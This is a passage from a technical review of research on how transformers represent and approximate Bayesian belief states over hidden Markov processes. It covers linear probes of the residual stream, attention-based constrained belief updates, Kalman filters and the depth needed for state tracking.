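Each further 0 raises the belief in state 0 by less than the one before. With endless zeros, the belief approaches only 9/11, because the tokens are unreliable and the state may have just changed. The order of the tokens also matters, because later tokens count for more.

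A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Token 0, for instance, sends the three corners to (0.875, 0.063, 0.063), (0.346, 0.538, 0.115) and (0.346, 0.115, 0.538). The three possible tokens give three such triangles, sequences of two tokens give nine smaller ones, and sequences of three give 27. In the limit, the reachable beliefs form a fractal made of three shrunken copies of itself, one for each possible last token. An ideal predictor needs infinitely many belief states, even though three hidden states are enough to generate the data.

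### When next-token probabilities are not enough

In this version of Mess3, the probability that the next token is $i$ equals $0.26 + 0.22\,\eta_i$, so the belief contains exactly the same information as the next-token probabilities. For some other processes, the belief contains more. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1, the next token must be R, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the observer sees 1, 0 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next-token probabilities are the same in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the process differ.

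The contexts 0, 1 and 1, 0 give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after it. If the next token is 1, an observer who saw 0, 1 knows that this 1 was R and that a 0 must follow. An observer who saw 1, 0 knows that it was the fixed 1, so the token after it is random. A predictor that treated both contexts alike would lose accuracy on that later token.

Shai and colleagues cite an existing theorem about recurrent networks. A recurrent network can access the past only through its current state, so to predict as well as possible, it must keep in that state all the information relevant to any future token. The same argument does not settle the question for transformers, because later positions can still read earlier tokens directly. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesized that a transformer holds the full belief somewhere in its residual stream.

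### The first experiments

They trained small transformers only to predict the next token. The models had four layers, each with one attention head of width 8, a residual stream of width 64 and a context of ten tokens. The training data came from two processes. One was a version of Mess3 with clearer tokens and slower changes ($\alpha = 0.85$, $x = 0.05$). The other was RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 reachable beliefs.

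For every possible input and every position, the researchers recorded the residual stream $a$ and calculated the exact belief $b$. Ordinary linear regression then found the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2 .$$

On Mess3, the fitted points from the final layer reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or 0.0003 using the vectors after the last layer normalisation, so the typical error was about 0.02 for probabilities between 0 and 1.

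A regression from 64 numbers to three might produce a triangle from almost any data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on only 20% of the data, the other 80% still formed the fractal with a similar error. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell along with the model's prediction loss.

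As explained above, Mess3 cannot show that the model represents anything beyond the next token, but RRXOR can because many of its beliefs share the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the RRXOR beliefs linearly, but the concatenated vectors from all layers did. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues explain that a model can drop a distinction before its last layer if the next token does not depend on it, so the final vector need not contain the whole belief.

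The RRXOR result is strong evidence that the layers' activations together contain the belief information, but weaker evidence of a single internal belief. The researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one vector, and no component of a transformer reads all the layers at once. Shai and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the model performs Bayesian updates. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require a linear code, and the appearance of one after training is an empirical finding.

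### Beliefs beyond ordinary probabilities

Many different hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so it is unclear which model's states a network should represent. Riechers and colleagues answer that the arrangement of beliefs in the smallest possible model is unique up to a linear map, and a linear fit cannot distinguish arrangements that differ only by such a map. To find the smallest model, they allow generalised hidden Markov models, whose matrices may have negative entries as long as every sequence gets a valid probability. The update rule stays the same, but $\eta$ may no longer be a list of probabilities.

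This makes models of some processes far more compact. No finite hidden Markov model generates the four-token Bloch Walk process, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, does. Beliefs about the qubit's state lie in a disc instead of a triangle. Neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate the Moon process, but a generalised model with three dimensions can. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on such data and found the same arrangement of beliefs in all of them. In transformers and one kind of recurrent network, similarities between pairs of fitted beliefs matched the predicted similarities with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. For approximations that use only the last three tokens, the $R^2$ was between 0.36 and 0.56 on the quantum and post-quantum processes. The fit was poor for untrained networks.

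The networks are still ordinary, non-quantum programs, and Riechers and colleagues note that the number of dimensions needed to imitate qubits this way grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The Bloch Walk also has the same weakness as Mess3. The published matrices imply that each next-token probability is 0.25 plus or minus about 0.069 times one coordinate of the belief, so a network that predicts well already has the disc in its output. Another of their quantum processes, FRDN, is a stricter test. It has only two tokens, so its next-token distribution is a single number, but its belief has three free coordinates. Riechers and colleagues report that the trained networks represent these beliefs linearly too, again in the vectors of all layers taken together.

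### Several hidden processes at once

Shai and colleagues worried in 2024 that in realistic data the belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Two independent processes with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief has eight free numbers. But if the observer's beliefs about the two processes are independent, the joint belief can be computed from two separate beliefs with two free numbers each.

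Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers represent beliefs about several processes jointly or separately. They merged the outputs of three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes into one of 432 tokens, so the vocabulary did not reveal the separate processes. A joint belief varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs together vary in ten. To capture 95% of the variance, a joint representation would need 135 dimensions and a separate one ten, and the trained model needed 11. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles to each other, and the split was already visible in the token embeddings. A wider model with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

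Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that keeping a separate belief about each of the five processes would no longer be accurate. An observer cannot tell whether a given token is real, and a real token would be informative about all five processes, so the beliefs about them become linked. Within a few hundred training steps, the models still went through a stage in which their representations had about ten dimensions. They later added dimensions when there was a lot of noise, but mostly did not when there was little. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. Each process's belief again corresponds one-to-one with the odds of its next output, so the experiment tests the format of the representation.

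### Information that is present but may not matter

A linear fit shows that one can calculate the belief from the residual stream, but the model itself may never make that calculation. The exact belief is a function of the tokens, and attention copies information about earlier tokens to later positions, so the residual stream will contain some information about the belief whether or not the model uses it.

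In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) shows how serious the problem can be. He trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes whose tokens revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely. A linear fit recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, respectively. He then ran the same fit on an untrained transformer and on a plain list of the last four tokens. The table shows the remaining error, measured as the divergence between fitted and exact beliefs.

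| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and the list of tokens had the highest $R^2$ every time. This seems to contradict Riechers and colleagues, whose untrained networks failed, but the difference may be due to the processes used. In the processes here, the last four tokens nearly determine the belief, and even a network with random weights passes recent tokens along. A high $R^2$ is therefore informative only when simple summaries of the recent past fail on the process and the result is compared with that of an untrained network.

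Interventions gave a more favourable result. Abdullah X grouped the trained model's internal vectors into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced the vector at one position with one from another sequence. With clear tokens, the replacement changed the output by an average of 0.009 when the new vector came from the same cluster and 0.236 when it came from a different one. With barely informative tokens, the figures were 0.001 and 0.003. Cluster membership therefore affects the output when tokens are clear, but four clusters describe the model's internal state much more coarsely than a continuously varying belief would.

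### Language models that read hidden Markov sequences

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on models trained on ordinary text. They gave 12 open language models long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models without fine-tuning, so the language models had to work out each process from the prompt. Their predictions generally approached an ideal observer's as the context grew. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear fit using up to 243 directions recovered the exact belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward, and the fitted points formed a noisy version of the expected fractal.

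To test whether the model uses the belief, the researchers took 1,024 pairs of contexts that favour different hidden states. They ran the model on one context and changed the vector at the last position using information from the other. Their most selective method made the smallest change that caused the linear fit to return the other context's belief. Beyond the first layers, this shifted the next-token prediction towards the one that suits the other belief, so at least part of the information the fit recovers affects the output.

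For a process with slow changes and noisy tokens, replacing the part of the vector that encodes the belief with its value from another context did not shift the model's predictions to match in layers 0 to 2, even though the belief could already be read accurately from those layers. Replacing the entire vector failed as well, probably because later layers gather the evidence again from earlier positions, which the replacement leaves untouched. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was easy to read, but no replacement worked at any layer. Replacing the entire vector close to the output should roughly reproduce the model's prediction for the other context, so this failure suggests that the model's predictions did not follow the belief even without any replacement.

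Dai and colleagues conclude that language models do not carry out exact inference. They think the models learn something closer to a weighted vote of the last few tokens, because changing the vector to match such a predictor steered the output better than matching it to the other approximations they tried. Their own one-layer, one-head transformer supports this for an easy case. It attended mostly to recent tokens and learned nearly the same output weights as the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens.

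For the large models, the evidence is less clear. The weighted vote uses scores for the next token, which are closer to the output than a belief about hidden states would be. The experiments also measure the intervention's effect only on the next prediction. If a model updates a belief, the altered belief should also change predictions several tokens later in the way Bayes' rule requires. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Abdullah X tested this.

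### Curved beliefs and steering

In a related experiment that used numbers instead of hidden states, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Beliefs*) prompted Llama-3.2-1B with whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's next-number probabilities were close to the true curve. When the curve's average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average followed quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle.

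As the average varied, the internal vectors traced a smooth curve. Sarfati and colleagues took vectors for an average of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. Halfway, the model predicted an average of 500, but with a spread far wider than the intended 100. When they moved the vectors along the curve instead, the spread stayed closer to 100.

They conclude that a single straight direction is often an inadequate description of a belief. This need not conflict with the linear fits above. If a model represented the probabilities themselves linearly, the midpoint between the two bell curves would be an even mixture of them, with peaks at 300 and 700, an average of 500 and a spread of about 224. Straight-line steering would widen the spread in that case too. The experiment shows that the vectors influence the prediction in an orderly way, but it does not show whether they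 represent a belief about the average or the prediction itself.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

The language models in both of these studies learned from ordinary text, but the prompts were artificial. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. Jerpelea nudged the internal vectors of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Because the nudges and the writing model were known, Jerpelea could calculate an ideal reader's exact belief at every token.

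A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on this text partly tracked the variable. A linear fit to the exact beliefs reached an $R^2$ of 0.49. It picked the right state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader. A second transformer, trained on text with the same eight states but random jumps between them, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first model's score therefore reflects recognising the current state from recent words. The difference of 0.08 plausibly comes from learning which states can follow which. Consistent with this, the two models did equally well on the opening stretch of each document, before the state first changed.

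The first model also arranged the eight states in a ring. Jerpelea averaged its internal vectors for each state, using only those opening stretches so that a previous state could not affect the result. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted these averages best. The ring explained 38% of the differences between the averages, so it was not the main pattern, and neither control model showed it. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so these results do not show whether the model's predictions depend on the beliefs or the ring.

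A trained transformer can arrive at the right beliefs without using the exact update. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 and found the expected fractal at the end of the layer, but a different one immediately after attention.

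## How does attention approximate a belief update?

Exact Bayesian updating is recursive, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. In the Mess3 example with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the belief in state 0 after one token 0 is 0.6. Accounting for a possible change of state lowers it to 0.48, and a second 0 raises it to 0.735. The effect of the second 0 depends on 0.48, which summarises everything that came earlier. A head in the first layer has no such summary. It can only add contributions that each depend on one source position, whereas the exact rule multiplies and renormalises.

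### A sum of separate corrections

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief is possible under this restriction. Their constrained belief update starts from the stationary distribution $\pi$, the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run. It then adds one correction for each token:

$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \big[\Pr(S_i \mid Z_j = z_j) - \pi\big] .$$

Here $S_i$ is the hidden state after token $i$, and $Z_j = z_j$ means that token $j$ was $z_j$. Each bracket is the change in belief that token $j$ would justify if it were the only token observed.

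To calculate a bracket, let $p_z$ be the belief after a single token $z$, starting from $\pi$. The transition matrix $T$, the sum of the matrices $T^{(z)}$ over all tokens, then carries this belief forward to the present:

$$\Pr(S_i \mid Z_j = z) = p_z\, T^{\,i-j} .$$

In our example, $\pi$ is one third for each state and $p_0$ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so a token 0 at the current position adds 0.267 to the belief in state 0. A token 0 one step back adds 0.147, because the state may have changed since. After two zeros, the sum is $0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747$, close to the exact value of 0.735.

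Piotrowski and colleagues also write the rule with a version of $T^{(z)}$ whose rows are each rescaled to sum to one. That version gives 0.522 after a single 0, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.6. For Mess3, the corrections in the two versions differ only by a constant factor of about 0.71, so a linear fit to a model's activations cannot distinguish them.

Adding works well when each token is weak evidence. Suppose the hidden state never changes. If one token is $1 + a$ times as likely in some state as it is on average, and another is $1 + b$ times as likely, the exact rule multiplies the probability of that state by $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$ before renormalising. The constrained update keeps $a$ and $b$ but drops the product $ab$, which is negligible when both are small.

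### From the transition matrix to the attention pattern

For Mess3, carrying a correction forward is simple. The transition matrix has $1 - 2x$ on the diagonal and $x$ everywhere else, so

$$T = (1 - 3x)\,I + x J ,$$

where $I$ is the identity and $J$ is a matrix of ones. A correction is a difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero and $J$ maps it to zero. Each step therefore just multiplies the correction by $\zeta = 1 - 3x$. With $c_z = p_z - \pi$, the whole rule becomes

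$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \zeta^{\,i-j}\, c_{z_j} .$$

Piotrowski and colleagues derive this as a special case of a spectral formula. If $T$ is diagonalisable, its powers are $T^n = \sum_\lambda \lambda^n T_\lambda$, where $\lambda$ runs over the eigenvalues and $T_\lambda$ projects onto the eigenspace of $\lambda$. The eigenvalue 1 gives the stationary distribution, and the others determine how fast evidence fades. For Mess3, the only other eigenvalue is $\zeta$, which is 0.55 in our example.

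The formula now has the same form as a head's output. The factor $\zeta^{i-j}$ depends only on distance, so the attention weight can supply it. The correction $c_{z_j}$ depends only on the source token, so the OV circuit can supply it. Let $m_j = W_{OV}\hat{x}_j$ be the content that position $j$ sends, and let $f$ be a linear map from the residual stream to the plane of the belief triangle. Matching the terms for each source gives

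$$A_{ij}\, f(m_j) = \zeta^{\,i-j}\, c_{z_j} \quad (j < i), \qquad\qquad f(x_i) + A_{ii}\, f(m_i) = c_{z_i} .$$

Since $m_j$ is the same for every destination, the attention weight on a given source must shrink by a factor of $\zeta$ with each position the destination moves further away. All vectors sent from the same token must point in the same direction, and each vector's length must be inversely proportional to the attention weight it gets from the next position.

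The constrained update seems to conflict with the softmax, because its coefficients $1, \zeta, \zeta^2, \dots$ add up to more as the sequence grows, while attention weights always sum to one. The freedom to choose the vectors' lengths resolves this. For $\zeta = 0.55$, the following weights satisfy every condition:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from position 1 | 1 | | | |
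| Weight from position 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | | |
| Weight from position 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.450 | |
| Weight from position 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |
| Length of $f(m_j)$ relative to $c_{z_j}$ | 1 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Multiplying the attention weights from position 4 by the vector lengths gives 0.166, 0.303, 0.55 and 1, the required powers of 0.55. The first position gets an unusually large weight from its neighbour, and its vector is shorter. In this solution, the embeddings contribute nothing in the plane of the triangle.

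### What the trained models learned

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer on about 15 million tokens for each of many settings of $\alpha$ and $x$. They recorded the residual stream for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. They trained the models only to predict the next token, without building in the constrained update.

For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the learned weights closely followed the theory. The attention pattern hardly depended on which tokens were present and decayed with distance $n$ as $(1-3x)^n$. The OV circuit's output vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weight from position 2 to position 1 was much larger than the weights between other neighbours, and the first position's vector was correspondingly shorter. The token embeddings lay near the centre of the triangle.

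Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the exponential decay before they derived the equations, so the decay alone is not an independent test. The relation between attention weights and vector lengths is a better test because it follows from the theory and is not something a network would obviously learn. One prediction failed at the first two positions, where the embeddings pointed in the opposite direction to the one expected, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They also ran no interventions, so their evidence is a detailed match between predicted and learned weights.

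The sum after attention forms a fractal, because each new token shrinks all earlier corrections by the same factor and adds one of three vectors. The MLP then bends this fractal into the fractal of exact beliefs. It works on one position at a time and receives nothing further from earlier tokens, so it can succeed only because different histories still produce different sums. The sum is a little like a number written in digits, with older tokens in smaller places. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's operation as a continuous stretching and compressing of the plane, but give no formula for it.

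Piotrowski and colleagues' main analysis covers a single layer. The version they presented at ICML adds deeper models, in which later layers refine the constrained beliefs that the first layer produces.

### Where adding goes wrong

The table compares the two rules for $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$. Each entry lists the beliefs in states 0, 1 and 2.

| Tokens | Constrained update | Exact belief |
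|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0, 0 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 |
| 0 without end | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 |
| 0, 1 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 |
| 1 without end, then 0 | 0.437, 0.526, 0.037 | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 |

The constrained update becomes overconfident when zeros repeat, because every new 0 adds 0.267 to the belief in state 0, however likely that state already was. The exact increase is also 0.267 when the state's probability just before the token is one third, but it drops to 0.255 at 0.48 and to 0.218 at 0.6. In the last row, after a long run of 1s and a single 0, states 0 and 1 are equally likely, but the sum is still higher for state 1.

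The MLP has to correct these errors, which grow quickly as tokens become more informative. At $\alpha = 0.9$ and $x = 0.15$, a single 0 gives a belief of 0.9 in state 0. A second 0 brings the sum to 1.21 for state 0 and −0.11 for each of the other states. The residual stream can hold these values, but they are no longer a probability distribution. For long runs of one token, this happens whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\tfrac13 + 2x$, a threshold of 0.63 in our example.

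Piotrowski and colleagues found that the constrained update closely matched the vectors after attention for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6. The mismatch grew gradually outside this range, but the overall structure stayed similar. This fits the argument about weak evidence, because the range is around $\alpha = \tfrac13$, where tokens reveal nothing about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out what the attention layer computes instead when tokens are highly informative.

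This leaves a gap at one of the most studied settings, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, where two equal tokens give a sum of 1.29. The first experiments on belief geometry used these values, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses them to study how the mechanism varies with scale.

Separate corrections fail for a more basic reason in some processes, such as RRXOR, where every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. A single earlier bit gives no information about the current hidden state, because an observer who knows only that bit does not know its place in the cycle or the bits around it. The correction from each earlier token is therefore zero. Only combinations of bits carry information about the state, and a sum of separate corrections leaves them out.

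### Alternating signs and a second head

If $x$ is greater than one third, $\zeta = 1 - 3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence that it was in state 0 one step ago is evidence against state 0 now. The same evidence from two steps ago counts in favour of state 0. The corrections have coefficients $1, -0.5, 0.25, -0.125$ and so on.

One head cannot produce this pattern because its attention weights are never negative. It could reverse the sign of every correction and let the skip connection handle the current token, which would give the token one step back the correct sign. But the token two steps back would also be negative, when it should be positive.

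Two heads can solve the problem if one reads from tokens an even number of steps back and passes on their corrections unchanged, while the other reads from tokens an odd number of steps back and flips the sign of their corrections. Within each head, the attention weight falls by a factor of $\zeta^2$ every two positions, so no weight has to be negative.

The trained models behaved as this account predicts. Piotrowski and colleagues found that models with one head produced an incomplete version of the belief triangle and made worse predictions. In models with two heads, the attention patterns alternated, the heads' vectors pointed in opposite directions, and the final beliefs closely matched the exact ones. One layer with two heads was enough for good predictions in every setting they tested. When the first layer has many heads, however, individual heads no longer correspond to terms of the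 formula.

Mess3 is also a particularly easy case, because all its corrections fade at the same rate. If a process has several eigenvalues, different parts of a correction fade at different rates, so the correction's direction changes with distance. A head's attention weight can change only the length of the vector it sends, so computing the sum exactly for such a process generally takes several heads.

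### Linear prediction from recent tokens

Dai and colleagues provide partly independent support with a one-layer, one-head model trained on a three-state process, the smallest model they found that reliably solved the task. Its vectors allowed accurate predictions only after attention. Its output weights more closely resembled those of the best linear predictor from recent tokens as the predictor's window grew, up to about six tokens.

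Like the constrained update, a linear predictor of this kind adds one contribution per token, but it fits all the contributions together to account for the overlap between neighbouring tokens. For Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the best linear estimate of the hidden state from a long history multiplies a token's influence by about 0.47 per step, compared with 0.55 in the constrained update. The decay that Piotrowski and colleagues report fits 0.55, which suggests that the MLP accounts for the overlap in their models.

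Dai and colleagues also show that a sum over single tokens leaves out information about their combinations. The exact prediction from the last $n$ tokens is a linear function of indicators, one for each possible combination of those tokens. With three possible tokens and a window of eight, there are 6,561 combinations but only 24 single-token indicators. They prove that an MLP can compute the combination indicators from the single-token ones, but the required width grows exponentially with the window length.

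### Counting evidence with normalisation

Components other than an MLP can also correct the result of attention. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies a simpler problem in which the hidden variable does not change. A hidden cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each of two effects matches it with probability $p$. The model receives tokens for the cause and both effects in random order, so it sometimes has to predict the cause from its effects.

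If $p = 0.8$, one positive effect makes a positive cause four times as likely as a negative one, which is a probability of 0.8. Two positive effects make it 16 times as likely, which is a probability of 0.94. The second effect doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of this ratio. But an attention head that averages the two tokens gets the same result from two positive effects as from one.

The 45 trained models each had two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. In each model, only one attention layer was useful, and it roughly averaged the tokens. Its output was very nearly the sum of two token terms that did not interact. After attention, the belief had only three values: positive, negative, or zero if the effects disagreed.

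The final layer normalisation supplied most of the missing factor. Each token's vector records both the evidence and which of the three variables the token belongs to. The three identity vectors sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and the identity part of the stream shrinks when a second token arrives. Normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, which is now smaller, so the belief grows. If the identity part made up the entire vector, the belief would exactly double.

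Mohammadpour and Franke used three sets of tokens with different values of $p$. In one set, they never trained the models to predict the cause from both effects. The models still did far better than chance on that set, but the second effect did not quite double the evidence, because the vectors shrank only 67% as much as in the other two sets.

Shifting the vector after attention along the belief direction changed the model's predictions of both the cause and the effect it had not yet seen. The two predictions changed together approximately as Bayes' rule requires. This intervention gives stronger evidence that the model uses the belief than a linear fit does, although the task involves at most two pieces of evidence and no changes of state.

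### Processes that change with every sequence

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set a harder task in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They drew a new five-state hidden Markov model for every sequence and gave its probabilities in a header at the start, so the transformer could not memorise one update rule and had to use the probabilities in the header.

A nine-layer model with 2.68 million parameters learned to update beliefs almost perfectly. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from that of the exact predictions by an average of 0.000075 bits on sequences with 20 observations, the length used in training. The average difference was 0.0125 bits with 30 observations and 0.0288 with 50. At the training length, its full predicted distributions also closely matched the exact ones.

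The smooth growth of the error is weaker evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Nine layers cannot apply 50 updates one after another, and the error at 50 observations is almost 400 times the error at 20. The model might combine updates in groups, or use an approximation that happens to be very accurate at the training length. Mechanisms that predict well at one length can perform very differently at longer ones. A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but 1.79 bits at 50, where the largest possible entropy is about 2.32 bits.

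Their analysis of the layers suggests a division of labour like the one in Mess3. A linear readout of the exact entropy improved most across the MLPs, which they take to mean that the MLPs do most of the numerical updating. But entropy measures only how uncertain a belief is, so this doesn't show how the model reaches the belief.

### Kalman filters

For one important class of processes, a sum of separate contributions is exactly right. In a linear dynamical system, the hidden state is a vector of continuous numbers, such as the position and speed of an aircraft. At each step, a matrix $A$ transforms the state, and an observer receives a noisy linear measurement $y_t$ of it. The Kalman filter is the best linear method for estimating the state. Once its gain matrix $L$ is constant, it computes

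$$\hat{s}_t = (A - LC)\,\hat{s}_{t-1} + L\,y_{t-1} ,$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the estimate and $C$ is the measurement matrix. This rule never multiplies evidence from different measurements and never renormalises. Starting from zero and applying it repeatedly gives

$$\hat{s}_t = \sum_{k = 1}^{t} (A - LC)^{k-1} L\, y_{t-k} ,$$

so each measurement makes its own contribution, which depends only on its value and its distance. If the state is a single number and $A - LC$ lies between 0 and 1, this is the same kind of fading sum that a head learns for Mess3.

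*Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) constructs a single softmax attention layer whose estimates stay within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's at all times. The layer takes recent measurements, each paired with one of its own earlier estimates, and the value pathway computes one Kalman step from each pair. The attention weights are larger for steps whose results are close to the newest one, and sharpening the weights brings the output closer to the Kalman estimate. If the layer reads only the newest pair, it is exactly the Kalman filter.

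The recursion in this construction therefore comes from feeding the estimates back in, not from attention. The construction doesn't show that a transformer can filter a sequence of measurements in a single pass, and Goel and Bartlett explicitly leave open what a transformer would learn in training.

Other constructions are more elaborate. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) builds the Kalman filter from elementary transformer operations, with reserved slots in the input for intermediate results. It presents this as a proof of what the architecture can represent, not of what it learns. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) considers the harder case in which the model must infer an unknown system from its prompt. It bounds the error that deep transformers without softmax can achieve, and proves that a broad class of single-layer ones is fundamentally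 limited. *Dual Filter* (2025) instead changes the architecture, defining a layer that takes and returns one belief per position and is designed to leave the exact beliefs unchanged.

### How much depth does filtering need?

With enough layers, a transformer can multiply the update matrices together instead of relying on separate corrections. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, construct transformers in which each layer doubles the number of tokens the product covers, as attention can do when following a chain of links, so $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers cover $n$ tokens. The construction needs two heads per layer and a width that depends on the number of hidden states but not on the sequence length.

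Normalisation makes the general case harder to compute. When every move between states is certain, numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits are enough. When moves are random, the entries of the matrix product shrink exponentially. In Mess3, a typical sequence of 120 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-57}$, too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Hu and colleagues therefore assume $O(n)$ bits of precision and add an MLP with $O(\log n)$ layers for the final division. The task itself may not require this. A common factor cancels in the division, so rescaling the products after each layer could keep the numbers in range.

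Hu and colleagues also trained transformers with one to seven layers, each on one fixed process, with sequences of up to 120 tokens. In several tasks, the training targets were the exact beliefs, a much more direct training signal than next-token prediction. A model passed at a given length if its error at that length stayed below 0.05 or 0.1.

A constant number of layers was enough for randomly chosen hidden Markov models and for linear dynamical systems. The influence of earlier tokens fades quickly in these processes, so recent tokens nearly determine the belief. The same is true of Mess3 with $\zeta = 0.55$, where a correction shrinks to 0.3% of its original size after ten steps. One layer of fading corrections works well in such cases.

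For processes with long memories, the longest sequence a model could handle grew roughly as $2^L$ with the number of layers $L$, in line with the construction. The main exception was a seven-layer model on a matrix multiplication task, whose limit stayed below 26 tokens under every training schedule tried. The researchers did not examine how the successful models worked, so the scaling does not establish that the models learned the doubling method.

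A one-layer recurrent network handled all the tasks at the full length and learned faster. This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, whose recurrent LSTM network did about as badly on hidden Markov models as a network with neither attention nor recurrence. The results probably differ because Hu and colleagues used one fixed process per network, so the recurrent weights could store its update rule, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' network had to read a new rule from every header. The ranking of architectures also depends on tuning. In their comparison of architectures, Agarwal and colleagues report an error of 0.049 bits for a transformer nearly the same size as the one that reached 0.000075.

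In one task, each token moved a hidden state around a cycle, and the data rarely revealed the state. Transformers of every depth failed at this task, even on short sequences. Transformers did learn to follow the same kind of cycle when the training targets included the state at every step, so the scarce training signal probably caused the failures, rather than a lack of depth.

These cyclic processes are the opposite extreme from Mess3. Each token rearranges the states but, on its own, leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so every correction in the constrained update is zero. The influence of old tokens never fades, and an observer who knows the starting state and every token can still determine the current state with certainty by applying the rearrangements in order.

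## Why is tracking a changing state hard for a fixed number of layers?

A shell game is a simple process of this kind. Five cups in a row hide objects A to E, and each token swaps the cups at two positions. If the tokens swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, the row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA, so A ends at position 5. If the same swaps come in reverse order, A ends at position 3.

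Working out where the objects are is an example of state tracking, which means computing a system's current state from its starting state and a sequence of updates. The same problem arises in code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a line that swaps the values of two variables.

The updates belong to a monoid, a set with an associative rule for combining two elements into one and an identity element that changes nothing. If every element also has an inverse that undoes it, the monoid is a group. The word problem is to compute the product of a sequence of elements. For the shell game, the group is $S_5$, the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects.

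Seven bits are enough to store the state, since there are only 120 arrangements. Someone watching the game only has to remember the current row and update it after each swap. Each layer of a transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, and the first layer has no current row to update.

### When beliefs are certain

The shell game is also a hidden Markov model. Let the hidden state be the position of one ball, and let each of the ten possible swaps be equally likely at every step. The matrix for swap $z$ is then $T^{(z)} = \tfrac{1}{10}P_z$, where $P_z$ is the matrix that exchanges the two positions, and the exact belief update becomes

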